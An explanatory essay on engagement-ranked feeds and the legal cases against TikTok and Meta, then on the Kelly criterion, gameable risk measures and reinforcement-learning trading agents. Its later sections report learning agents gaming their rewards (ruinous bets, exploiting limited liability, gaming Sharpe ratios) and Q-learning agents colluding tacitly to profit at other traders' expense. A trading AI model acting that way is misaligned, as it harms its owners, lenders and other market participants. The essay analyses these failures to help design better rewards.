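The largest experiments on feed ranking found no detectable political effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram, and gave a random part of each group a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that, over three months, those users spent less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different content, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't detectably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced like-minded sources also found no detectable change in attitudes.

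Meta's experiments only switched the algorithm off, and they found no effect. Meta's defenders could reasonably take this as evidence that ranking has little influence on politics, but the experiments did not test the effect of switching the algorithm on. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they switched the algorithm off on X, so their results conflict with Meta's only if switching an algorithm off must undo the effects of switching it on.

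Switching to a chronological feed may not undo the effects of a ranked one. People who switched to X's algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and an account that someone follows keeps appearing in their chronological feed. After seven weeks, these users' chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Most of Meta's users had spent years with a ranked feed before the experiment began. The ranked feed had already influenced whom they followed, and three months of chronological order couldn't reverse that.

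Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the asymmetry might have arisen because people who had actively chosen the chronological feed were easier to persuade. These people were somewhat older and better educated than the rest, and they may also have differed in ways that no survey recorded, such as how much they like to control what they read. Adjusting for age, education and other known characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but it can't rule out differences in personality.

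A chronological feed also changes several things at once. On Facebook it reduced uncivil content but increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources. If some of these changes calm people and others agitate them, the effects can nearly cancel out. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues reported in 2024 that Meta had also altered its ordinary news feed around the election in ways that reduced untrustworthy news, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

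### Moving only the hostile posts

For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed only how X's feed ranked one kind of post. They built a browser extension that reordered the feed as people scrolled, using a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, such as support for political violence. The extension moved those posts down for some people and up for others. The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants.

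People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. Each shift was a little over two points on a 100-point scale, which the researchers compared to about three years of change in the United States as a whole. They found no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

This is the strongest evidence that the order of a feed can make people dislike each other. It doesn't show that X's own ranking has done so, because the researchers deliberately chose hostile posts, while X's formula selects them only to the extent that they attract reactions. However, an audit by Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking did favour hostile posts, by 0.24 standard deviations. Together, these findings suggest that X's algorithm should increase polarisation somewhat, but Gauthier and colleagues looked for such an increase and didn't find one.

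These findings can all be true. A concentrated change to the feed may shift feelings in ten days even though a diluted one did not in seven weeks, especially since the algorithm on X also brought in entertainment. The effect may also fade, and Piccardi and colleagues measured it only during and just after the change. Feelings about the parties are probably harder to shift than opinions about a war or a set of court cases, which people were still forming in 2023.

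None of these experiments could measure what happens when everybody's feed changes at once. Each changed the feeds of a few thousand to tens of thousands of people, while politicians, newspapers and friends kept writing for the ranking everyone else had. If engagement ranking has made public debate nastier by rewarding nasty writers, that affected both the treatment and control groups, so comparing them would not detect it.

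### TikTok and explicit signals

The legal cases concern a different harm. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, by failing to assess and reduce the risk that its "For You" feed draws people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials called the case their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

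Officials examined around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They deliberately excluded illegal videos and those that broke TikTok's own rules, and focused on trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok", whose videos can look harmless individually. They said the harm comes from seeing hundreds or thousands of such videos in a row. A score that rates each post separately, like X's, doesn't account for this cumulative effect.

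The Commission says that when someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss, TikTok's system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest", according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). According to Martin, the Commission also found that TikTok's remedies don't work. Its attempts to vary the feed are ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops having an effect after a while.

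TikTok disputes the findings and can still challenge them before any final decision. If it loses, it could be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. When the Commission accused it in February of addictive design, a spokesperson told Gizmodo that the charges were "categorically false and entirely meritless". Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them.

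Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the two articles at issue require a platform to assess the risks of its design diligently and to take reasonable measures against them. The Commission could therefore win without proving that the feed made anyone ill.

Claims about rabbit holes in general warrant some caution. Critics once made a similar charge against YouTube, but later research found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, as Milli and colleagues recount. That explanation is less convincing for TikTok, whose main feed depends much less on whom people follow.

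The Commission wants TikTok to change the proxy its recommendations are based on, from signals such as viewing time to what users explicitly say they want. The evidence from Twitter suggests that this would make a feed calmer and would suit people who regret what they watch. It would do less for a fifteen-year-old with an eating disorder who searches for extreme diets, since that user's explicit requests and viewing time both indicate an interest in them.

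A proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, would make part of this demand a legal requirement. The Commission introduced it in September 2026. One clause would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children, and officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired it. The clause's effect will depend heavily on how "solely" is interpreted. X's formula already subtracts points when users tap "not interested", so a company might argue that a feed very like X's complies.

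### The order against Meta

A New Mexico court has gone further than the Commission in blaming the feed but has done less to change it. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, $375 million in total. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's separate claim that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, and ruled for the state on 6 August.

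His reasons appear in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He found that Meta ranks posts to maximise engagement for all users, including teenagers, and that features designed for this purpose harm them. He cited an internal Meta presentation from June 2023, according to which "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who analysed Twitter's formula (see the previous section), testified that Meta could instead optimise for safety or well-being, or ask users more often what they value.

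MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that Meta's platforms are a nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that damage teenagers' health. He didn't treat the harm as a malfunction, so on his findings the ranking was reward hacking when judged against the teenagers' or the public's objective, but not against Meta's.

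Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treating young people, according to CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M* (2026). He also ordered Meta to change its products for users under 18 in New Mexico. The changes include a limit of 90 hours a month, restrictions on AI chatbots, and mandatory warnings (Education Week, 2026), as well as the removal of "like" counts and restrictions on overnight notifications (Amnesty International USA).

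The state had also asked the judge to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, but he refused, according to PPC Land (2026). His order grants "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms" (p. 60, quoted in rawveg, *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*, 2026). The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports that he thought ordering such changes could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech and with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

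The order therefore restricts the feed but does not change its reward, so within the limit of 90 hours a month, Meta may go on ranking posts for teenagers exactly as before. The limit works out to three hours a day, which would affect the heaviest users. According to the order, the top 1 percent of the state's teenage Facebook users spend at least 290 minutes a day on it, or about 145 hours a month. Meta has said it will appeal.

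Three weeks later, Meta agreed to pay $17.1 billion to settle similar claims by 29 states, and a federal judge approved the deal (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Some critics say the settlement lets state officials control speech indirectly, but Weiland (2026) disputes this in *No, the Meta Settlement Isn't a First Amendment Problem*.

### Is the harm to teenagers proven?

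Sceptics accept that many teenagers are unhappy but doubt that social media is the reason. Much of the New Mexico evidence is correlational. High school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36 percent more likely than the rest to have symptoms of depression and 25 percent more likely to have attempted suicide. The same pattern could appear if unhappiness led teenagers to use social media more, or if trouble at home caused both.

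The state's expert Zachary Ward tried to deal with this by adjusting for other causes that the survey had recorded. He estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 has a mental health concern they wouldn't have had without social media, and that these children make up 21 percent of those with any such concern. This adjustment can't remove the effect of causes the survey didn't record. The two figures also imply that nearly half of all children that age have at least one concern, so the definition must be broad and presumably includes some fairly mild problems.

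Other researchers have found much weaker links. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski calculated in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in adolescents' well-being across three large surveys. The US National Academies concluded in a 2023 review that the research didn't support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The judge cited that review for other explanations of the decline in teenagers' mental health, including gun violence, poverty and isolation.

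These averages could hide serious harm to a minority. If a feed made one teenager in fifty very ill and had no effect on the others, it would explain almost none of the variation in a survey. The Commission's case is about such a minority. Neither the surveys nor the National Academies' conclusion can rule it out, though that doesn't prove that many people are harmed.

The word "addiction" is also disputed, and the main American diagnostic manual doesn't recognise social media addiction as a disorder. Anna Lembke, who runs an addiction clinic at Stanford, told the New Mexico court that she was seeing an "explosion" of patients addicted to digital media, but patients at an addiction clinic aren't typical users. According to an internal Meta presentation from 2022, 18.3 percent of teenage Instagram users had behaviours "associated with problematic use", though problematic use can mean anything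 from losing sleep to feeling guilty about the time spent.

Meta also argues, in its attempt to overturn another verdict, in Los Angeles, that the young woman who sued was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The argument has some merit, since people wouldn't scroll for hours through content that didn't interest them. But ranking determines which content a person gets and how much of it comes in a row. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, reordering existing posts was enough to change how people felt.

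The best evidence against the sceptics comes from experiments in which people give up or cut down on social media. The psychologist Jean Twenge testified in New Mexico that such people become less lonely and less depressed. If so, social media causes some of the harm. But people who give up Instagram lose the messages, the photographs of parties and the late nights along with the ranking, so these experiments can't show whether the same app would be better if it ranked posts by a different score. Gauthier and colleagues ran the one good experiment that isolated ranking and also measured well-being. They found no effect on the well-being of their participants, who were adult X users with an average age of about 50.

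The sceptics are therefore right that no published experiment has isolated the effect of ranking on teenagers' mental health. TikTok, however, may have the data to measure this effect. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of TikTok videos about sadness and suicide. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported that an internal TikTok review found he had been in a control group of about 10 percent of users, from whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. US senators demanded an explanation in August 2026.

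We can't tell from one death whether the changes would have saved him. Companies normally test a new feature by withholding it from some users, but a medical trial that did this would need the participants' consent and a rule for stopping once the treatment was shown to work. If TikTok chose the group at random, it could compare millions of users with the protection to millions without it, including on outcomes too rare for any survey to measure. This would be better evidence about ranking than anything the New Mexico court heard.

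## Why does maximising expected profit lead to ruinous bets?

Expected profit is the average profit across all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A few very large wins can pull that average up even if almost every outcome is a loss, so an agent that maximises it may accept near-certain ruin. This failure can be shown with arithmetic, without the surveys and experiments needed to find out how feeds affect people.

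### Staking everything

Suppose a trading agent can bet repeatedly on an event that happens 60 percent of the time. The bet pays even money, so a stake of $10 either earns $10 or disappears. If the agent stakes a fraction f of its money, a win multiplies its money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The average multiplier for one round is

0.6 × (1 + f) + 0.4 × (1 − f) = 1 + 0.2f

This is largest when f is 1, so an agent maximising expected profit should stake everything. Because the rounds are independent, their averages multiply, so the agent should stake everything in every round.

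After ten rounds of this, expected wealth is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.19, times the starting sum. But a single loss empties the account, so the agent has money left only if it wins all ten rounds. The chance of that is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent, and the agent would then have 1,024 times what it started with.

The calculation is correct. If a thousand agents each started with $100 and bet independently, about six would finish with $102,400 each, and the thousand would hold $619,000 in total on average. That might please someone who owned all of them, but the owner of a single agent would almost certainly lose the whole $100.

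### The Kelly fraction

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, saw that maximising expected wealth means betting everything, and in 1956 he suggested maximising the long-run growth rate instead, as *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* recounts.

After n rounds with H wins, the agent's money has grown by a factor of (1 + f)^H × (1 − f)^(n − H). Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Dividing by n gives the growth per round, and over many rounds the share of wins settles near 0.6, so the growth rate approaches

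g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

The slope is zero at the maximum, so 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. The agent should stake 20 percent of its current wealth each round, and its wealth then grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.0201, or about 2 percent a round. For any even-money bet with a winning chance p above one half, the same steps give f = 2p − 1.

| Stake each round | Expected wealth after ten rounds | Median wealth after ten rounds | Chance of a profit | Logarithmic growth per round |
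|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.16 | 63% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 | 63% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 2.16 | 0.98 | 38% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | 0.6% | −∞ |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake, but median wealth peaks at a stake of 20 percent. Above about 39 percent, the typical agent loses money even though the odds are in its favour.

The logarithm of wealth treats equal ratios equally, so halving an account lowers it by as much as doubling the account raises it. Losing everything sends the logarithm to minus infinity, so no prize can make up for a 40 percent chance of losing everything. A designer can build this into an agent by rewarding each step with ln(wealth after ÷ wealth before) instead of the profit in dollars. These rewards add up to the logarithm of total growth.

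Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, discuss a similar game in which a fair coin adds 50 percent to the stake or takes away 40 percent. The average gain is 5 percent a round, but a fully staked account loses 10 percent after one win and one loss, because 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.9. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) simulated ten agents that staked everything for 1,000 rounds, and all ten ended with almost nothing. The researchers also trained agents on the game with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. These agents chose less extreme stakes but still lost money. According to the Kelly calculation, their money would have grown if they had staked a quarter of it each round.

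Baumann and colleagues call such a process *non-ergodic*, meaning that the average across many agents at one moment differs from what a single agent experiences over time. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli proposed valuing money by its logarithm, for psychological reasons. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* argues that he had inadvertently replaced the average over many players with the growth rate of one player's wealth.

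People don't find the Kelly stake intuitive either. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 finance students and young professionals $25 each and half an hour to bet on a coin they knew came up heads 60 percent of the time. Winnings were capped at $250. Eighteen players bet everything on a single flip at some point, and 28 percent of the group went bust.

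Even with the Kelly stake, most players would finish far below the average. Without the cap, players who staked 20 percent on each of 300 flips would finish with an average of about $3.2 million, but the median would be $10,504. Only about 4 percent of players would reach the average.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that Kelly's rule is not right for everyone. He accepted that, over a long enough run, someone who follows it will almost certainly end up richer than someone who bets differently. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a 1979 paper written almost entirely in words of one syllable, he conceded that the Kelly bettor would very probably "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk", but denied that this was a reason to change his tastes.

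His earlier paper, *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling*, gives a counterexample. Suppose a person values wealth x at x^γ/γ, where a lower γ means more caution. As γ approaches zero, this function behaves like the logarithm. On the 60 percent bet, someone with γ = ½, who values money by its square root, should stake 38 percent of their wealth, while someone with γ = −1 should stake 10 percent. These stakes are the same whether the person plays ten rounds or ten thousand, so a long horizon doesn't make the Kelly stake right for everyone.

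Unlikely runs of luck can determine the best bet even though the long-run share of wins is almost certain to be close to 60 percent. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) explains that extreme runs become rarer over a longer horizon, but their effects on wealth become larger. The runs that determine the best action are luckier than typical for a moderately risk-averse person and unluckier than typical for a more cautious one. The economists take no position on whether it is sensible to base a decision on such unlikely events.

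William Ziemba, a long-time advocate of Kelly betting, concedes most of this in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016). He describes 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, in which each bet had an average profit of 14 percent of the stake. With Kelly stakes, the median run turned $1,000 into $17,269, but the worst turned it into $18. Halving every stake cut the median to $8,043, but it also cut the share of runs that lost at least half the money from 8.4 percent to 1 percent. Ziemba sensibly recommends such fractional stakes to people who want more security, and in doing so he accepts that their attitude to risk matters.

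Every reward formula assumes some attitude to risk, so someone has to ask the owner how much risk they will accept. Rewarding profit assumes that the owner is indifferent to risk, while rewarding log return assumes that they have exactly the attitude implied by the Kelly criterion.

The designer also has to know how much other wealth the owner has. Suppose a person values total wealth by its logarithm and has $100,000 in the bank, plus a $25 account that can make ten of the 60 percent bets. This person should stake the whole account every time, because losing $25 hardly matters and even ten straight wins would grow the account to only $25,600. The all-in policy is therefore reward hacking if the account holds someone's savings, but not if it holds a tiny part of their wealth.

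### Borrowing

Few real investments double or become worthless in a day, but borrowing can produce gains and losses that large from an ordinary one. Suppose an asset rises 5 percent on 60 percent of days and falls 5 percent on the rest. An agent that borrows enough to hold four times its own money in the asset gains or loses 20 percent of that money each day, which matches the Kelly stake. If it holds twenty times its own money, it either doubles that money or loses all of it each day, as in the all-in bet.

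An agent that maximises expected profit has no reason to stop there, because each extra dollar it borrows adds a cent of expected profit a day, ignoring interest. *Analyzing Sequential Betting with a Kelly-Inspired Convective-Diffusion Equation* points out that maximising the average means betting everything or, where possible, borrowing to bet more. If the agent bets thirty times its own money, it loses one and a half times its account on a bad day and ends up in debt.

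If an agent can't lose more than its own money, borrowing can make even a bad investment attractive. Suppose the odds are reversed, so that the asset falls on 60 percent of days, and the agent holds forty times its own money. A good day triples the account, and a bad day costs the agent only what it had. Its expected profit is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1, or 20 percent of the account, while the lender expects to lose an amount equal to 60 percent of the account. An agent might learn to make such bets in a simulator that ends each run when the account reaches zero and never charges it for the debt. Human traders can face the same incentive, as *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) notes, because they share in profits through bonuses but can walk away if they fail.

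Long-Term Capital Management, a US hedge fund backed by Nobel prize-winning economists, lost more than $4 billion in a couple of months. In InvestorDaily's *Sharpe ratio flatters active managers*, Mr Crosby blames the fund's heavy borrowing.

### Doubling up after losses

Several of Haghani and Dewey's players thought they should raise their stakes after losing. The classic version is to bet $1 on a fair coin, double the stake after each loss, and stop at the first win, which always leaves the gambler $1 ahead. A gambler with $1,023 can cover ten bets. The chance of losing all ten is 1 in 1,024, so each attempt almost always earns $1 but very occasionally loses $1,023, and the expected profit is exactly zero.

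A gambler who takes out the winnings and repeats this 100 times has a 91 percent chance of winning every time. After about 710 attempts, the chance of having been wiped out reaches 50 percent.

An agent that maximises expected profit has no reason to double its stake after each loss on a fair coin, since every way of betting on the coin has the same expected profit. An agent learns to double up when its reward counts winning days, or when its reward is based on a record too short to include the ruinous loss.

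### Selling insurance against rare events

A trade that gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 150 otherwise has an average loss of 0.51 (0.99 − 1.50). An agent with the correct odds would refuse it, but trading agents mostly learn from past prices. The chance that 50 such trades include no loss is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent, and in that case the record shows a gain of 1 every time.

An agent that learns from such a record will prefer this trade to the 60 percent bet, which earns only 0.2 on average for each 1 staked. The agent would need 299 trials of the trade to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one loss. It is using the past average as a proxy for expected profit, and choosing the trade raises that average while reducing future profit.

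Selling insurance or certain options brings small regular gains and rare large losses. An option lets its buyer trade at a price fixed in advance, and the seller keeps the fee but must pay up if the market moves far enough. According to *Option Strategies*, one such strategy had a very attractive record on data from 1985 to 2002. Some of that return was probably fair payment for bearing a real risk, so a good record doesn't prove that the trade is bad. But it gives little evidence about losses so rare that they may not occur in the period it covers.

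Searching through many strategies makes the problem worse. A developer who tests ten versions of the losing trade on separate 50-trial records will find about six with no losses, and will pick one of those. Even when there is no hidden disaster, one of ten worthless strategies will usually look good by luck. A learning algorithm that tries thousands of policies on the same few years of prices can closely fit random movements in those prices. The blog Daily Speculations cites a 2014 paper by David Bailey and colleagues for the estimate that ten tests are very likely to turn up a strategy with a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 1.6, which most investors would think excellent.

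Yerra and Allam (2026), in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, show how such a result can fail further tests. Their method of picking stocks from news gained 307 percent over five years, against 244 percent for holding all thirty stocks equally. The advantage reversed when they raised the assumed trading cost from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. When they divided the stocks into three groups by how much news each received, the method did worse in every group than holding that group's stocks.

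### Rewards that count risk

The usual remedy is to add the missing risk term to the reward. The table lists the common formulas and the stake that maximises each one for a single round of the 60 percent bet, assuming the account starts at its peak and ignoring interest.

| Reward | Formula | Best stake |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | average profit | 100% |
| Log return | average of ln(wealth after ÷ wealth before) | 20% |
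| Sharpe ratio | (average return − interest rate) ÷ standard deviation of returns | any stake; the ratio is always 0.20 |
| Drawdown penalty | average profit − α × average of drawdown² | 25% ÷ α, up to 100% |
| Expected shortfall penalty | average profit − λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases | 100% if λ is below 0.2, 0% if it is above |

The Sharpe ratio doesn't penalise staking everything, because doubling the stake doubles both the average return and the standard deviation, leaving the ratio unchanged. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides logarithmic growth by its standard deviation, and by that measure the best stake on this bet is zero.

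*Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst p percent of cases. It also doubles when the stake doubles, so penalising it leads the agent to bet everything or nothing. *PPO-HRAP* (Duong and Huynh, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in training trading agents, where mild penalties leave the agent almost fully invested and strong ones push it out of the market. The squared drawdown penalty does produce intermediate stakes, but the designer sets the stake by choosing α. An α of 1.25 reproduces the Kelly stake, and 0.25 permits the all-in bet.

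### Gaming the Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio counts unusually high returns as risk. A fund that earns 4, 6, 4 and 6 percent in successive years has an average return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percent, so its ratio is 5 if the risk-free interest rate is zero. If it earns 30 percent in the last year instead of 6, the average and standard deviation both rise to 11 percent, and the ratio falls to 1. A manager can therefore raise the ratio by giving up the highest returns.

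*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) shows how a manager with no skill at prediction can use options to raise a portfolio's Sharpe ratio. In one example, holding a stock index for a year has a ratio of 0.631. The manager then sells options that give up most of any gain above 12 percent, and others that require the manager to pay if the index falls by more than 12 percent. Beyond that threshold, the portfolio loses about 3.6 points for each further point the index falls. The ratio rises to 0.743, close to the maximum of 0.748. These figures assume that everyone knows the true odds, so the gain doesn't depend on a lucky record. A short history without a crash would make the strategy look even better.

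In 1998 a Dallas hedge fund, Integral Investment Management, boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. Goetzmann and colleagues, relying on a Wall Street Journal report, suggest that selling options of this kind partly explained the ratio. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million on its investment in the fund.

The economists also found that a manager whose returns so far are below the interest rate can improve the final ratio by borrowing heavily for the rest of the period. This reward therefore encourages a version of doubling up after losses. The same four economists found in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007) that gaming substantially affects popular measures even when trading is expensive.

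### Gaming the other penalties

A drawdown penalty depends on losses that have already happened, so it doesn't penalise a seller of rare-event insurance until the disaster. An agent can also avoid the penalty by never investing. Duong and Huynh found that a fixed penalty cut the largest drawdown to 9.5 percent, against 34.1 percent for simply holding the index, but the agent earned only 5.9 percent in three years. Their own method earned 27.6 percent. A penalty doesn't guarantee smaller losses, since Yerra and Allam's penalised agent had a larger drawdown than an equally weighted portfolio of the same stocks.

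Expected shortfall captures the risk of the trade that can lose 150, provided the agent knows the odds. The worst 5 percent of cases consist of a 1 percent chance of losing 150 and a 4 percent chance of gaining 1, which gives an average loss of 29.2. But expected shortfall can miss a rarer disaster. Suppose an agent sells an insurance policy for $11,000 that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing it $1 million. Within the worst 1 percent of cases, the average payout is $10,000, so the agent still makes $1,000 on average. Its expected shortfall is therefore negative, and a penalty based on it rewards the agent. Selling a thousand such policies against the same event increases the reward, even though the agent could then owe $1 billion.

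Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, prove that when a market offers trades like this in unlimited quantity, a limit on expected shortfall does not restrain a trader whose own losses are capped. My example needs an implausible-sounding buyer, willing to pay 110 times the expected cost, but Armstrong and Brigo found that such trades existed in some ostensibly reasonable models of S&P 500 options. Whether they existed depended heavily on how the model set the odds. A limit based on a risk-averse valuation of wealth worked better, because it counts large losses more than proportionally.

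Combining several measures doesn't remove the problem. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025) warn that a single measure can encourage reward hacking, and propose a weighted sum of four. One is the Treynor ratio, which divides the return above the risk-free interest rate by the portfolio's sensitivity to the market. A trade that has gained 1 every time, whatever the market did, has a measured sensitivity of zero, and the ratio grows without limit as sensitivity approaches zero. They argue that the reward stays bounded, but they assume a sensitivity of at least about 0.3.

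The 2007 paper offers a measure that, under certain conditions, managers can't game. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, gives the formula:

Score = 1/((1 − γ)Δt) × ln(average of ((1 + return)/(1 + interest rate))^(1 − γ))

Here Δt is the length of each period in years, and γ now measures aversion to risk. As γ approaches 1, the score becomes the average log return above interest, so maximising it gives the Kelly stake. The economists suggest a γ of 2 or 3, which would mean staking about 10 or 7 percent on the 60 percent bet. The designer still has to choose γ, as Samuelson would have insisted. The score also comes from past returns, so 50 trials of the losing trade without a loss would still look like a riskless profit.

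## What have profit-seeking trading agents done in simulations and real markets?

A trading agent in an experiment has to learn its odds and may have no favourable bet to make, unlike the all-in bettor of the previous section, which has a favourable bet and knows its odds exactly. Rewarding trading agents only for profit has led some to gamble and at least one to hardly trade at all.

### Market makers and their inventory

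A *market maker* is a trader that constantly offers both to buy and to sell. If it offers to buy a share at $99.50 and to sell it at $101, and it buys and sells 100 shares at those prices, it earns $150 even if the share's value never moves. If it only buys, it is left with 100 shares that may lose value. Traders call these holdings *inventory*, and a cautious market maker keeps its inventory small.

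In *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner, Savani and colleagues (2018) trained agents in a simulator built from eight months of real order data for ten European shares. The obvious reward was profit, which combines the money earned from the gap between buying and selling prices with the gain or loss on inventory when the market moves. Agents trained on this reward built up large, lopsided inventories. They had moved from market making to betting on the direction of prices, and their results varied widely from day to day.

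The researchers then reduced the reward for inventory gains but not the penalty for losses. Suppose an agent holds 1,000 shares and the price is equally likely to rise or fall by 10 cents, so its expected profit from holding them is zero. If the reward counts only $40 of a $100 gain but all of a $100 loss, the average reward is −$30, and the agent learns to sell the shares. Shrinking gains and losses equally made matters worse, presumably because the average reward for holding shares was still zero and the penalty for losses was now smaller.

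With the lopsided version, the day-to-day variation in profit fell for all ten shares. Average profit rose for five and fell for five. For HSBC, an average daily loss became a gain, and the standard deviation shrank by a factor of about fifteen. For Santander, average profit fell by 85 percent.

The Santander result looks like what the theory predicts, with more profit and far more risk. But the test covered only 40 days, and the profit-only agent's results varied so much that its average was within one standard error of zero. For HSBC, the profit-only agent didn't make a profit, so the case doesn't meet the criterion for reward hacking. Spooner and colleagues suggest that large swings in the value of the inventory obscured the small, steady earnings from the spread, which made it hard for the agent to learn what its actions were worth. The risk term therefore improved results partly by making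 learning easier, and not only by discouraging risk.

Later researchers have mostly accepted that a market maker's reward needs such a term. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that rewards based only on profit can produce ineffective and unstable agents. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of inventory at every step, and describes this as common in the field. It also adds changes in the value of the agent's inventory to the reward as they happen. These additions cancel out by the end of the run, so this shaped reward speeds up learning without changing which policy is best.

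In a small experiment in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (Nand and Guney, 2026), the profit-only agent had the opposite problem. Nand and Guney trained two agents over 400 short episodes on simulated prices. One learned from profit alone, while the other was also penalised when its inventory grew too large or its cash ran too low. The profit-only agent earned exactly nothing for long stretches. Nand and Guney infer that it had set its buying and selling prices so far apart that nobody would trade with it. The penalised agent earned considerably more.

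If this inference is right, the agent had estimated that most available trades would lose money. Avoiding them is a sensible way to maximise expected profit when the odds look bad, but it was still a failure by the reward's own standard, since the other agent's results showed that profit was possible. Profit-only rewards lead to huge bets only when the agent predicts that those bets will make money on average.

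### Collusion without an agreement

A trading agent can also do harm while making steady profits for its owner, if the money comes from other people in the market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which a few agents know what an asset is worth. The other participants are traders who buy and sell at random, investors who ignore the news, and a market maker who sets the price after seeing the total orders.

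If the better-informed agents all trade heavily on what they know, the price moves close to the true value and little profit is left. They all earn more if they all hold back, but each could earn still more by trading heavily while its rivals hold back. Suppose two such agents each earn 8 a round when both hold back and 6 when both trade heavily. If only one trades heavily, it earns 10 and the other earns 3. Ordinary competition leads both to trade heavily, whereas a cartel would have both hold back.

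The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. They could not communicate, and each saw only market prices and values, and its own trades and profits. They still earned profits above the competitive level across a wide range of conditions. Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened.

One kind of collusion works through the price. If the last price moved only moderately in response to the asset's value, the agents hold back again. If it moved sharply, which suggests that somebody traded heavily, they all trade heavily for a while. With the payoffs above, an agent that trades heavily while the others hold back gains 2 at once and then loses 2 in every round of retaliation. With a discount factor of 0.9, two such rounds amount to a loss of 3.42, which outweighs the gain, but with a factor of 0.5 the loss is only 1.5, which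 doesn't. In the simulations, too, this kind of collusion grew stronger as the discount factor rose.

The agents learn this behavior by trial and error, without planning it. Early in training, when rivals act at random, heavy trading looks most profitable. Once all the agents trade heavily, its profits shrink, and through occasional experiments they learn that holding back earns more in the rounds after a moderate price movement. Holding back then produces another moderate movement, which keeps the pattern going. The pattern depends on prices that reveal what the agents did, so it breaks down when there is too much random trading or too few investors who ignore the news.

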